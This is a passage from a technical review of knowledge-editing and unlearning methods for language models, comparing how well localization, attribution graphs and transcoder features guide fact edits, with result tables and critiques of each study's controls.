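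Most unlearning methods specify only what the model should output, so they might not use a correct location even when given one. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another test on Llama, training the MLPs to reproduce the outputs of the model that had never learned the planted facts. The random region could do this about as well as the correct one. In an earlier experiment without planted facts, random regions also did better than those chosen by three existing localization methods, although the researchers had to adapt two of the methods to work on value vectors.

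A more recent experiment, *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to localization. The researchers planted the personal details of synthetic people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which were the only weights that group's data could change. Ordinary text mixed into the same training could change all the weights. They then compared existing unlearning methods with one that was given the locations of the weights holding the data to be removed.

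The existing methods barely targeted those weights. Boglioni and colleagues measured targeting with a score that is 0.5 for indiscriminate changes and 1 for perfect targeting. The best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, and the informed method scored 0.915. Yet in ordinary tests on the smaller model, SimNPO removed email addresses almost as well as the informed method.

The difference appeared when the researchers tried to recover the information. They trained each model a little further on other people's details, then prompted it 200 times about each of 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten. Models leaked the fewest email addresses after the informed method and a large share after AlphaEdit, which Boglioni and colleagues adapted for unlearning. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the informed method.

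The two studies may not conflict, because Lee and colleagues measured what the model produced immediately after unlearning, while the clearest difference in *LACUNA* came after further training. Location could matter little for suppressing an answer but more for keeping it suppressed. However, Boglioni and colleagues report no comparison with a random set of weights of the same size, so restricting changes to a small part of the model might have helped wherever that part was. The informed method also used a different training objective from the others, which might explain some of the difference. Running the same method on random weights and repeating the attack would show whether location mattered.

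### Neurons that promote the answer

The best case for localization in fact editing comes from methods that look for something more specific than a layer. FiNE, which Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Precise Localization of Memories*, chooses individual MLP neurons for each fact. It scores neuron $i$ by how much it directly raises the logit of the current answer:

$$c_i = q_i\, (v_i \cdot u_t)$$

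Here $q_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, $v_i$ is its value vector, and $u_t$ is the column of the output matrix for answer token $t$. FiNE takes the highest-scoring neurons, about 20 per fact, and learns a change to each one's value vector. It does not edit the last few layers because changing them makes the model's text much less fluent.

On counterfactual edits, FiNE did far better than ROME at leaving other facts about the same subject unchanged. In Llama 2, for example, 92.6% of these facts survived a FiNE edit and 49.1% survived a ROME edit. Pan and colleagues also ran the control that this comparison needs, replacing the selected neurons with random ones and keeping the rest of the method the same:

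| Model | Neurons edited | Edited prompt | Other names for the subject | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Selected | 99.8% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| | Random | 85.6% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Selected | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| | Random | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Selected | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| | Random | 100.0% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

Editing random neurons preserved other facts almost as well as editing the selected ones, and far better than ROME did. Most of FiNE's advantage in locality therefore seems to come from the small size of its edit. FiNE changes tens of thousands of weights, while ROME changes tens of millions. Selecting the neurons does improve how well the edit carries over to other names for the subject, by 11 to 30 percentage points.

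Part of this gain may come from the choice of layer. The selected neurons are mostly in the higher layers, while the random ones can be in any layer. When Pan and colleagues restricted the selection to layer 5 of Llama 2, the score for other names fell to 73.7%, about the same as for random neurons. When they restricted it to layer 15, 20 or 25, the score was between 86% and 87%. Random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones would make a fairer control.

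An earlier version of *Precise Localization of Memories*, submitted anonymously for review, applied FiNE's editing step to neurons chosen by Knowledge Neurons, the gradient-based method that did badly in Meng and colleagues' tests. Success on the edited prompt in GPT-J rose from 18.1% with Knowledge Neurons' own editing rule to 66.6% with FiNE's, so the rule had been much of the problem. But 66.6% is still below the 85.6% for random neurons. The two sets of neurons may differ in size, but the result at least shows that a more specific diagnosis isn't always better.

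Pan and colleagues also tested ROME without its localization step. Success on the edited prompt fell by only 2 to 3 points, and the share of other facts about the subject that survived the edit rose by 12 to 14 points. However, the generated text became less fluent, so removing the step was not a clear improvement.

### Layers that look up the fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing identifies the wrong components to edit. It ranks components by their effect on the final answer, which favours those that extract a fact and put it into words. If an edit changes only the extraction, the fact remains in the model, and another kind of question may bring it out. They therefore targeted the MLPs that look the fact up and add it to the subject's representation instead.

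For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer to identify the sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly, such as layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they first found the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then the MLPs that most affect the answer through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen MLPs and compared this with fine-tuning random components, random MLPs, all MLPs, the layers chosen by causal tracing, and the whole model.

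All the versions did about equally well on the edited prompt itself, but they differed when Guo and colleagues turned the prompts into multiple-choice questions. After edits that gave selected athletes a different sport, the version that changed the lookup layers chose the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than any other version. In a related test, they tried to make models forget which athletes play basketball. The models still picked the right sport from a list 11.0% of the time after changes to the lookup layers, 19.6% after changes to the whole model and 84.9% after changes to the layers chosen by causal tracing.

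They also retrained the edited models on the original answers for half of the altered athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Editing random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model was competitive with editing the lookup layers at resisting retraining, so the advantage is mainly over causal tracing. When the edits gave every player of one sport a new sport, most choices of where to edit performed about equally.

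The multiple-choice results are the best evidence that locating a fact can improve an edit, because they include random controls. But the researchers tuned the learning rate for only three of the versions and reused those settings for the rest. In the basketball test, editing random components left 95.2% of the original answers in place, and an unsuitable learning rate could partly explain why so few changed.

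FiNE and *Mechanistic Unlearning* point to different places. FiNE edits neurons that write the answer directly, mostly in higher layers, which are close to the components that Guo and colleagues advise against. Pan and colleagues' main tests include neither multiple-choice questions nor retraining, so it is unclear whether FiNE's edits would pass them. The studies also differ in their controls:

| Study | Random locations | Several locations tried in turn |
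|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | No | Yes, nine layers for every fact |
| Wang and Veitch | Yes | Yes, 24 random single heads |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Boglioni and colleagues | No | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Yes | Partly, five single layers |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | No |

None of them reports the stricter control of finding the best location by search on one set of facts and testing it on another.

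### Consequences for attribution graphs

An attribution graph identifies features on one prompt, whereas ROME uses layers chosen from average tracing results. This difference alone doesn't exempt graphs from the criticism of causal tracing, because Hase and colleagues also traced each fact separately, and the individual traces were no more useful for choosing a layer.

A better reason to expect something different is that a graph also indicates what each feature represents and whether it supports the wrong answer. This information is most useful when the intervention has little freedom. In steering, for example, the experimenter chooses only the strength once the features are fixed, so the choice of features matters a great deal. Birardi and Paulo's swaps of state capitals almost never worked with random features. ROME can adjust every number in a vector with thousands of entries, which lets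 it compensate for a poor location. A graph is therefore likely to help less on the edited prompt when a method can optimise its edit more freely.

Wang and Veitch's results also imply that correcting an answer by changing a feature doesn't prove that the feature caused the error. The random control in the state-capital experiment shows that the selected features were useful for steering, but an optimised edit elsewhere might have worked equally well.

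Attribution graphs might help to choose between the places to edit that FiNE and *Mechanistic Unlearning* favour. FiNE's score is essentially a neuron's direct contribution to the answer, which corresponds to an edge from a feature to the output in the graph. The graph also includes earlier features at the subject's tokens, where Guo and colleagues would expect an edit to be more likely to last. Ranking features by their total influence on the output doesn't distinguish these two kinds of feature, so someone using a graph for repair would have to check what each feature does and at which token.

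These six studies provide little evidence about correcting individual native errors. Wang and Veitch worked on false answers that Alpaca-7B gives by itself, but they changed its general truthfulness rather than single facts. The other five mainly inserted false facts or removed facts that the models had learned. When a model fails to recall something it knows, the place where it stores the fact may be working properly, so it is more useful to find where the computation goes wrong. In the Malaysian currency example, it went wrong in an attention head. An edit in another layer could override the answer, but it would leave that head unchanged. A test that scores only the edited fact can't distinguish such an override from a repair of the head.

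## Editing the features an attribution graph selects

ROME and its successors rewrite a whole weight matrix in layers that researchers choose in advance. An attribution graph could make an edit more selective by showing which features contribute to the old answer. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds an editor on this idea. For each fact, it takes a set of features from a graph and trains them to support the new answer, much as ROME searches for a new output at its chosen layer.

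### How SCAN makes and applies an edit

To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, SCAN first builds an attribution graph for the old answer, "Paris", using publicly available transcoders, one for each layer. It estimates the direct effect of one feature on another by multiplying the first feature's activation by a gradient. It then adds up direct and indirect influence, much as Ameisen and colleagues do, and prunes the weakest connections.

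The pruned graph still contains many features that have little to do with the Eiffel Tower. On 1,000 CounterFact prompts, about half of the selected features were at the prompt's last token, where they often represent the kind of answer the question calls for. Liu and colleagues compared a prompt about the mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes with one about Arend Lijphart, both Dutch speakers. The two graphs shared a feature that promotes "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic" and another that promotes "Korean" and "Japanese". Editing these features to change the model's answer about Stieltjes could easily change its answer about Lijphart as well. SCAN therefore keeps only the features active at the subject's last token.

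It then changes what these features write. Let $S$ be the set of selected features, $z_u$ the activation of feature $u$, and $d_u$ its decoder vector. SCAN replaces each $d_u$ with a new vector $\hat d_u$ and adds the difference to the residual stream:

$$\Delta h = \sum_{u \in S} z_u \left( \hat d_u - d_u \right)$$

Each feature contributes its share of this sum at its own layer. Over 50 training steps, the optimizer adjusts the new vectors to make "Rome" as probable as possible. The published objective has no term that penalizes changes to other answers, so the edit's locality depends on SCAN applying it only to the right prompts.

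To decide when to apply an edit, SCAN stores the new vectors together with the list of features they belong to. When another prompt comes in, it builds and prunes a graph for that prompt, too. It then compares the stored features with those selected for the new prompt by their Jaccard score:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of features in both sets}}{\text{number of different features in total}}$$

If the score exceeds 0.25, SCAN applies the stored edit. Suppose the edit has six features and a reworded question has five, three of which are also in the edit. Together they have eight different features, so the score is 3/8 = 0.375 and the model answers "Rome". If a question about another landmark also had five features but shared only one with the edit, the score would be 1/10 and the model would give its unedited answer.

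SCAN never changes the model's weights, so it is a kind of steering with a memory. It is more like GRACE or retrieval than ROME.

### Results after 1,000 edits

Liu and colleagues compared SCAN with six other methods after 1,000 sequential edits. The table shows their CounterFact results for three of these methods. MELO stores each correction in small additional matrices, which it switches on when an input is close enough to a stored input.

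| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | AlphaEdit | 55.4% | 18.4% | 32.6% |
| | GRACE | 100% | 0.4% | 99.8% |
| | MELO | 69.9% | 42.0% | 45.6% |
| | SCAN | 100% | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | AlphaEdit | 91.9% | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| | GRACE | 100% | 0.7% | 100% |
| | MELO | 88.0% | 32.5% | 64.6% |
| | SCAN | 100% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
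| Llama 3.1 (8B) | AlphaEdit | 97.7% | 39.6% | 45.9% |
| | GRACE | 100% | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| | MELO | 90.1% | 59.7% | 48.1% |
| | SCAN | 100% | 86.7% | 95.1% |

GRACE's edits take effect on the edited prompt but on almost none of its paraphrases, while SCAN's take effect on most paraphrases and still leave most neighbouring facts unchanged. SCAN also did well on two collections of true facts, with paraphrase scores on these three models of 91% to 98% on zsRE and 87% to 93% on WikiFactDiff, which contains changes to Wikidata between 2021 and 2023. MELO preserved unrelated facts somewhat better than SCAN on WikiFactDiff. Neither test was restricted to facts that the models got wrong, so the scores don't show how many of the models' own errors SCAN would correct.

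The gap between SCAN and the weight editors is probably overstated. Fang and colleagues reported 94.2% on paraphrases for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 after 2,000 edits, whereas Liu and colleagues report 39.6% on Llama 3.1 after 1,000. Part of this difference comes from Liu and colleagues' stricter scoring, which requires the new object to be the most probable answer, not just more probable than the old one. But they also used 3,000 samples of text instead of 100,000 to estimate which keys AlphaEdit should protect, which may have weakened the protection. MEMIT scored 0% on all the edited prompts in Llama 3.1, which also suggests unfavourable settings.

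After 3,000 edits, models with SCAN kept their original performance on six general benchmarks, including MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) and GSM8K. With MEMIT or RECT, another weight editor, accuracy fell towards zero after 2,000 edits. SCAN's stability is useful, but it follows largely from the design. The original model answers when a prompt matches no stored fact, and a mathematics problem is unlikely to match one.

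### How much the graph contributes

SCAN edits the features that the attribution graph selects, and it also uses the graph to help decide when an edit applies. Liu and colleagues tested this second use by comparing the features of edited prompts with those of their paraphrases and neighbours. In this comparison, a paraphrase should score above 0.25 and a neighbour below it.

| Model | Features compared | Paraphrases matched | Neighbours rejected |
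|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All features in the pruned graph | 42.1% | 40.9% |
| | Only those active at the subject's last token | 99.2% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | All features in the pruned graph | 41.4% | 40.4% |
| | Only those active at the subject's last token | 93.8% | 92.1% |

Without the position rule, the lookup favours the wrong prompts. On Qwen3-8B, the average edited prompt had more in common with its neighbours (0.297) than with its own paraphrases (0.258). This makes sense because a question about another landmark's city calls for the same kind of answer, and features for that kind of answer make up much of the graph.

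These matching rates are also close to SCAN's final scores, so few errors seem to arise after the lookup, which determines whether a prompt concerns the edited fact. On Qwen3-8B, the lookup matches 99.2% of paraphrases and the edit succeeds on 98.3%. It rejects 93.1% of neighbours, and 93.0% keep their answer. On Gemma-2-2B, the lookup matches 93.8% of paraphrases and the edit succeeds on 89.3%. It rejects 92.1% of neighbours, and 92.0% keep their answer.

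The position rule selects from features that remained after pruning, so these results don't show that the graph is unnecessary. Testing that would require running SCAN without the graph, using all the features active at the subject's last token or a random selection of them. Liu and colleagues report no such control, even in their appendix. The graph may well matter little for producing the new answer, because the settings allow 200 to 450 features per edit, depending on the model, and the optimiser can change every number in their decoder vectors. Wang and Veitch showed, using random attention heads, how easily an optimised edit can succeed at an arbitrary location.

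An even simpler control would search the prompt for the subject's name. CounterFact's paraphrases repeat the name exactly and its neighbours use other names, so a text search would find every paraphrase and reject nearly every neighbour. SCAN would have to beat this search on harder cases, such as questions that use a nickname or alternative name.

The graph could be most useful for distinguishing two questions about the same subject. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the features active at the end of "The Eiffel Tower" are the same whether the prompt continues "is in the city of" or "was designed by". Only pruning can distinguish the two cases, by keeping the features that matter for the city in one graph and those that matter for the designer in the other. CounterFact doesn't test this, because its neighbour prompts change the subject and keep the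 relation. The locality questions in HalluEditBench would be a good test, because they cover other facts about the edited subject. If SCAN failed it, a model edited to place the tower in Rome might also output Rome as the tower's designer.

The graph also makes the method take a lot of computation. SCAN has to run transcoders at every layer and trace up to 8,192 nodes for each prompt, including prompts unrelated to any edit. A graph explains only one output token, so a long answer might require several. Liu and colleagues report no running times and don't compare SCAN with retrieval, which at most doubled response times in the experiments by Thede and colleagues.

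The experiments also didn't include two-hop questions, and the lookup is likely to have trouble with them. Suppose SCAN has stored a new prime minister for the United Kingdom, and someone asks who leads the country where Charles Dickens was born. The prompt doesn't contain "United Kingdom", so it has no token where the stored subject ends. The lookup would need to identify the country from features at some other token, but SCAN selects features by position to avoid such general matches. If the question does name the subject, the edit may affect answers it shouldn't. SCAN trains the new vectors only to make "Rome" more probable, so asking which river flows through the Eiffel Tower's city might also produce "Rome".

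### Editing active features without a graph

A transcoder can make an edit more precise even without an attribution graph. Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026) describe a method called TransCoder-based Precise Editing (TCPE) in *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They permanently replaced one MLP of CodeLlama, a programming model with 7 billion parameters, with a transcoder. They then applied a ROME-style update to only the columns of the transcoder's decoder matrix whose features were active on the prompt.

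This restriction works because of how the matrix multiplies its input. If $k_*$ is the list of feature activations on the prompt and $\Delta W$ the full ROME update, the change in the layer's output is

$$\Delta W k_* = \sum_m (k_*)_m\, \Delta W_{:,m}$$

where $\Delta W_{:,m}$ is the column for feature $m$. An inactive feature has $(k_*)_m = 0$, so its column adds nothing to the corrected answer. ROME normally changes that column anyway, because multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ can produce non-zero values for features that are inactive in $k_*$. The unnecessary changes then affect other prompts on which those features are active. Leaving these columns alone removes that damage without weakening the edit. An ordinary MLP offers much less scope for this because far more of its neurons are active at once. In the transcoder, the four corrections together involved at most 147 of 16,384 features.

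Xue and colleagues tested TCPE on native errors in programming rather than factual recall. They asked the model to translate 600 functions from Java into D, a less common language, and checked each translation with ten tests. They grouped the failures by compiler message, such as the error that D won't automatically convert a string's length to an ordinary integer. For each of the four largest groups, they wrote a correction, inserted it into the model, and had the model translate all 600 functions again. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

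| Method | Targeted errors corrected | Correct translations broken | Correct translations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 42 of 141 | 56 of 345 | 345 → 344 |
| FiNE | 41 of 141 | 47 of 345 | 345 → 351 |
| LoRA | 41 of 141 | 36 of 345 | 345 → 362 |
| Examples in the prompt | 17 of 141 | 9 of 345 | 345 → 368 |
| TCPE | 46 of 140 | 24 of 350 | 350 → 384 |

The totals also include some functions outside the four groups that became correct after the edit. The paper's main result is a rise in accuracy from 57.5% to 64.0%. Replacing the MLP raised accuracy to 58.3% before any editing, so the corrections account for 5.7 of the 6.5 percentage points.

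This is one of the few tests of whether a repair carries over to other errors of the same kind. A handful of corrections fixed 46 functions, most of which the researchers had not corrected by hand. But ROME fixed nearly as many, so the transcoder doesn't explain why the repair carried over. TCPE's advantage is that it broke fewer than half as many correct translations as ROME. The researchers grouped the errors by compiler message rather than by a shared cause inside the model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a diagnosis can predict which errors a repair will fix.

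The choice of features has less support than the paper suggests. As a control, Xue and colleagues updated only the inactive features, which corrected just 2 of 140 errors. By the formula above, such an update can't change the output for $k_*$, so it was almost certain to fail. A random selection of active features would have been a better test. The result also depends on how active a feature must be before TCPE changes it. Across eight such thresholds, final accuracy ranged from 61.5% to 64.0%, and the headline result comes from the best one. At the worst threshold, the edited model translated 369 functions correctly, only one more than with examples in the prompt.

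Features seem easier to understand than neurons. In a blind comparison, the researchers judged 33 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, but only 4 of 50 MLP neurons. For the string-length error, the most active features responded to tokens such as "str" and ".length". Interpretable features help a person check what an edit will affect, even if looking at activations alone could have found the same features.

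Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared how features and neurons affect factual recall. They used sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B and 9B and a large collection of facts, each worded in several ways. Removing the most active features for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85% of its original value, while removing the fact's "knowledge neurons" lowered it by about 45%. A single feature typically had about three times the effect of a single neuron. However, a feature combines the activity of many neurons, so removing a feature is a larger intervention than removing a neuron. The procedure also replaces the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which itself loses some information.

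Chen and colleagues then developed FeatureErase, a method that uses features to choose which weights to edit. They first fine-tuned the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, and then tried to remove those facts. FeatureErase finds the MLP neurons that each selected feature depends on most and zeroes individual weights connected to them, whereas the neuron-based method zeroes every outgoing weight of a selected neuron.

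| Measure | FeatureErase | Neuron-based erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts erased, original wording | about 80% | about 65% |
| Facts erased, other wordings | about 70% | about 25% |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly | about 70% | about 20% |

These results favour features, but the methods also differ in how much they change. FeatureErase can change single weights, while its rival removes a neuron's entire output. In the experiments with FiNE, a small edit to random neurons also preserved other facts well, so some of FeatureErase's advantage may come from making smaller changes. The comparison doesn't include edits to random features, which would help test this.

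A more basic limitation of FeatureErase for correcting errors is that it can erase an answer but cannot supply the right one. Chen and colleagues say that replacing a fact would require a better way to translate features into weight changes. SCAN avoids this translation by never changing the model's weights, and TCPE avoids it by making the transcoder part of the model.

### Starting from the edit and finding the features

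*Circuit-Diff* edits the model first and then looks for the features that changed, whereas the usual approach is to use a graph to plan the edit. Its stated purpose is to find which features in a graph carry a fact, but it also shows what a weight edit does inside a model, which is rarely seen.

The procedure starts with a MEMIT edit to Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The researchers build one attribution graph for the original model and one for the edited model, using the same cross-layer transcoder for both. For each feature at each token, they calculate how far its activation $a$ and its influence $I$ on the answer have changed. If $A$ is the original graph and $B$ the new one, the ranking score is

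$$\phi = |\delta| \cdot \left| I^{(B)} - I^{(A)} \right| \qquad\quad \delta = \frac{a^{(B)} - a^{(A)}}{\max\left(a^{(A)}, a^{(B)}\right)}$$

A feature that appears only after the edit has $\delta = 1$, and one that disappears has $\delta = -1$. A feature's influence in each graph is its influence on that graph's answer, which is "Paris" in $A$ and "Rome" in $B$.

Directly comparing the original and edited graphs flags far too many features. Over 500 CounterFact edits, 94.4% of the features in the edited graphs counted as new and 27.2% of those in the original graphs counted as lost. The researchers therefore measured how much activations changed on prompts about neighbouring subjects, which the edit should not affect, and kept only features whose change exceeded the 99th percentile of those changes. This reduced the shares to 14.0% new and 3.2% lost.

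In the Eiffel Tower example, the features that disappeared were mostly at the prompt's final token in layers 15 to 25, where the model prepares to output "Paris". They included features for the Grand Palais, the Louvre and the French Revolution. New features appeared at the end of "Eiffel Tower" in layers 7 to 10, which are among the layers MEMIT edits, and at the final token in later layers. Some respond to Julius Caesar, Romulus and Remus, or rival popes in Rome and Avignon. The edit therefore seems to have activated a wider set of ideas about Rome, not only the word. This might help the model draw conclusions from the new fact, but the researchers didn't test whether it does.

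Some changes don't reflect the new fact. One feature in layer 7 was among the top-ranked features for 12 of 25 edits, although most of the edited facts were unrelated. It appears at the subject's token, within the layers that MEMIT changes, so it probably responds to the editing itself. Someone who looked only at the Eiffel Tower graph might have mistaken it for part of the model's knowledge about Rome.

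The researchers tested the selected features by changing them in the unedited model. They amplified the features that had appeared, to see whether this would promote the new answer, and suppressed those that had disappeared, to see whether this would weaken the old one. For comparison, they changed the same number of features with the highest influence in the ordinary graph. The table gives results for 24 edits, using the top 5% of features. Effects are in centred logits (a token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary).

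| Goal | Filter for changes on neighbouring subjects | Features chosen by Circuit-Diff | Features with the most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the new answer | Off | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| | On | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Weaken the old answer | Off | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| | On | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The method was clearly better at finding features that promote the new answer. It had no clear advantage for weakening the old answer, and with the filter on it did worse there than choosing the most influential features. These are favourable estimates for both methods because they use the best steering strength and range of layers for each set of features.

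The difference is suited to recall failures and missing facts. An ordinary graph for a wrong answer contains only active features, so it shows what to suppress but may omit the features for the right answer. *Circuit-Diff* finds those features by first making the model give the right answer. But this requires an edit that already works, at least for that prompt. The method could still be useful if steering with the features had fewer side effects than the edit, or if the same features corrected related errors. Its tests so far used only counterfactual edits and did not examine either possibility.

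### Checking a repair with the same transcoder

Redrawing the attribution graph may not show whether a weight edit has removed the fault, because the transcoder becomes less reliable on prompts about the edited fact. In *Circuit-Diff*, the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the answer that goes back to the prompt's tokens, fell by about 0.3 on those prompts after a single edit. In the Eiffel Tower example, it was 0.49 after the edit. Scores for neighbouring subjects barely changed.

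The definition of the error nodes helps to explain this. A transcoder learned to imitate the original MLP, and it sees the MLP's input but not its weights. Suppose an edit adds $\Delta W$ to the layer's second matrix, and let $k$ be the neuron activations that this matrix receives. In the lowest edited layer, where the input hasn't changed yet, the new error is

$$(m + \Delta W k) - \hat m = (m - \hat m) + \Delta W k$$

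Here $m$ is the original output and $\hat m$ is the transcoder's estimate of it. The entire edit ends up in the error term. Later features may respond to what the edit added, as the Rome features did, but the graph can trace them back only to an error node, so it doesn't explain what the new weights do.

A successful edit should therefore lower the replacement score too, so a drop isn't a sign that the repair failed. But it does limit what the graph can confirm. If the Paris features have disappeared, the later layers are no longer promoting "Paris" on that prompt. This doesn't show whether the edit removed the old association or only outweighed it, and part of the old computation could now be hidden among the errors.

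Completeness, the more lenient score, fell by only about 0.06, so reporting it alone would miss most of the problem. The problem gets worse with more edits. With ten facts edited into the same model, the replacement score on edited prompts fell from 0.47 to 0.36, and it stayed near 0.35 with up to 1,000 facts.

The researchers tried training the transcoder further on the edited model, but the score hardly recovered. The attempt was limited, because they trained on general Wikipedia text and stopped once the transcoder represented it as well as before the edit. This took only 100 steps, since one edit has almost no effect on general text. Training on many passages about the edited subject might work better, but it could also change what the features mean, and the graphs from before and after the edit would then no longer be directly comparable.

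SCAN and TCPE largely avoid the new error term because they write their changes into the transcoder's decoder vectors. However, these edits can make the graph's feature labels misleading. Researchers usually label a feature by the passages that activate it, and these stay the same when only its decoder vector changes. A feature that responds to the Eiffel Tower may keep its label after an edit makes it promote "Rome", so checking such an edit requires examining what each feature writes as well as when it is active.

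## Editing the circuit that carries a fact into later reasoning

An edit can succeed on its own prompt and have no effect on a question that depends on it. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model edited to change the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model answers "Hartford" when the question names Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

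Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, edited GPT-2 XL with ROME. The edited model correctly answered 61.5% of direct questions about the edited facts, but only 12.5% of questions that required the edited fact and one to three further steps. Editing does not cause all of this gap, because small models often fail to chain facts even before they are edited.

### Where the model looks up the second fact

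Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to find out when GPT-J identifies the bridge entity (Spain in the Picasso question). This technique multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the output matrix to show which words the model would favour if it stopped there. At the last token of two-hop questions, the signal for the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Direct questions showed no such peak for the subject before the answer emerged.

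They then weakened the bridge entity's signal at the last token. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the final answer, while weakening an unrelated word's signal had no significant effect. A similar test on MLP outputs suggested that the model looks up the second fact in layers 17 to 21.

This explains why the edit fails. ROME and MEMIT change early MLP layers, storing the new fact under a key that appears at the end of the word "Spain". The Picasso question doesn't contain that word. By the time the model has identified the country, the edited layers have already run, and the later layers retrieve the capital from weights the edit didn't change.

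If this is right, an edit to early layers should still work when the edited fact is the first step of the question. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET, a refinement of MEMIT, on two sets of about 300 two-hop questions. The edited model answered 64.3% correctly when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. Before editing, the model gave the old answers to 50.6% of the first set and 41.7% of the second, so the second set was only a little harder. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, report that WISE, which edits later layers, instead does worse when the edited fact comes first, because the model needs the fact before it reaches the edited layer.

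The early and late steps partly overlap. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, Zhao and colleagues restored single attention heads in a corrupted run, as in causal tracing, and found 54 that had a noticeable effect. The heads that mainly restored the bridge entity had a median layer of 23, and those that mainly restored the final answer had a median layer of 31. However, 31 of the 54 heads helped restore both the bridge entity and the final answer.

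The same account applies to some errors in unedited models. Yao, Fang and colleagues collected two-hop questions that these models got wrong although they could answer both steps separately. They looked for the bridge entity with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into another prompt so that the model puts its content into words. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity was detectable at the last token in 67.8% of cases, on average from layer 13 of 32. For the worst failures, where the model couldn't use the second fact in any two-hop question, the figures were 17.7% and layer 21.

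In these cases, the model seems to identify the bridge entity but fail to pass it on in time. Copying the activation from the end of the first step ("the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of") to the last token corrected many answers. In other failures, the bridge entity reached the last token but had too little effect, and strengthening it there worked better. These are native errors in combining facts, and the experimenters corrected them without supplying the answer. This is one of the closest matches between a diagnosis and a repair, but the correction lasts only during the intervention, and someone has to choose the right layers and tokens.

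In principle, a model can avoid the problem by writing out its reasoning. Once it has written "Spain", the second step is a direct question and the early edit applies. In GPT-J, a step-by-step prompt raised PMET's score on multi-hop questions only modestly, from 11.2% to 17.0%.

### Editing the deeper layers as well

Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, edits each fact twice. The first edit is an ordinary PMET edit to layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, using a direct prompt such as "The capital city of Spain is". For the second, they take a fact from Wikidata that leads to Spain and build a two-hop prompt from it, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". They use this prompt to write the new answer into layers 16 to 20, at the last token.

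On 3,000 MQuAKE cases with step-by-step prompts, IFMET answered 31.0% of the multi-hop questions, compared with 17.0% for PMET. Without those prompts, it raised the score on questions where the edited facts come at the end from 6.5% to 33.4%. To find out which part of the second edit mattered, the researchers changed one part at a time on a smaller set:

| Second edit | Multi-hop questions | Neighbouring facts unchanged |
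|---|---|---|
| None (PMET alone) | 15.9% | 78.6% |
| Two-hop prompt, deeper layers (IFMET) | 28.4% | 69.9% |
| Two-hop prompt, early layers | 15.1% | 70.3% |
| Direct prompt, deeper layers | 17.7% | 77.7% |

The third row is the most useful control. The two-hop prompts use the same kinds of relation as the test questions, and Zhang and colleagues describe no step that removes prompts too similar to the test. Some of IFMET's gain could therefore come from using near copies of the test questions for the edit. But the same prompts gave no gain when the edit went into early layers, so the location matters here. IFMET also loses almost nine percentage points on neighbouring facts.

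Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, choose the layers by scoring individual MLP neurons. A "value neuron" directly raises the probability of the answer $w$. Its score is

$$\mathcal{I}(v) = \log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

where $v$ is what the neuron adds and $h$ is the residual stream without it. A "query neuron" may have nothing to do with the answer itself, but it helps to activate value neurons in later layers. When the researchers removed the top 100 query neurons from one layer of GPT-J and the top 100 from another, performance on two-hop questions fell by 46% and 62%. The number of active value neurons in the next few layers fell from 77 to 17.

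ACE adds up the scores by layer, then edits the layers with the strongest value neurons, followed by those with the strongest query neurons. It uses the neurons only to select layers, and applies an ordinary PMET or AlphaEdit update to each selected layer's whole weight matrix.

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 37.0% | 20.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| ACE with PMET | 46.5% | 58.2% |
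| ACE with AlphaEdit | 49.2% | 61.5% |

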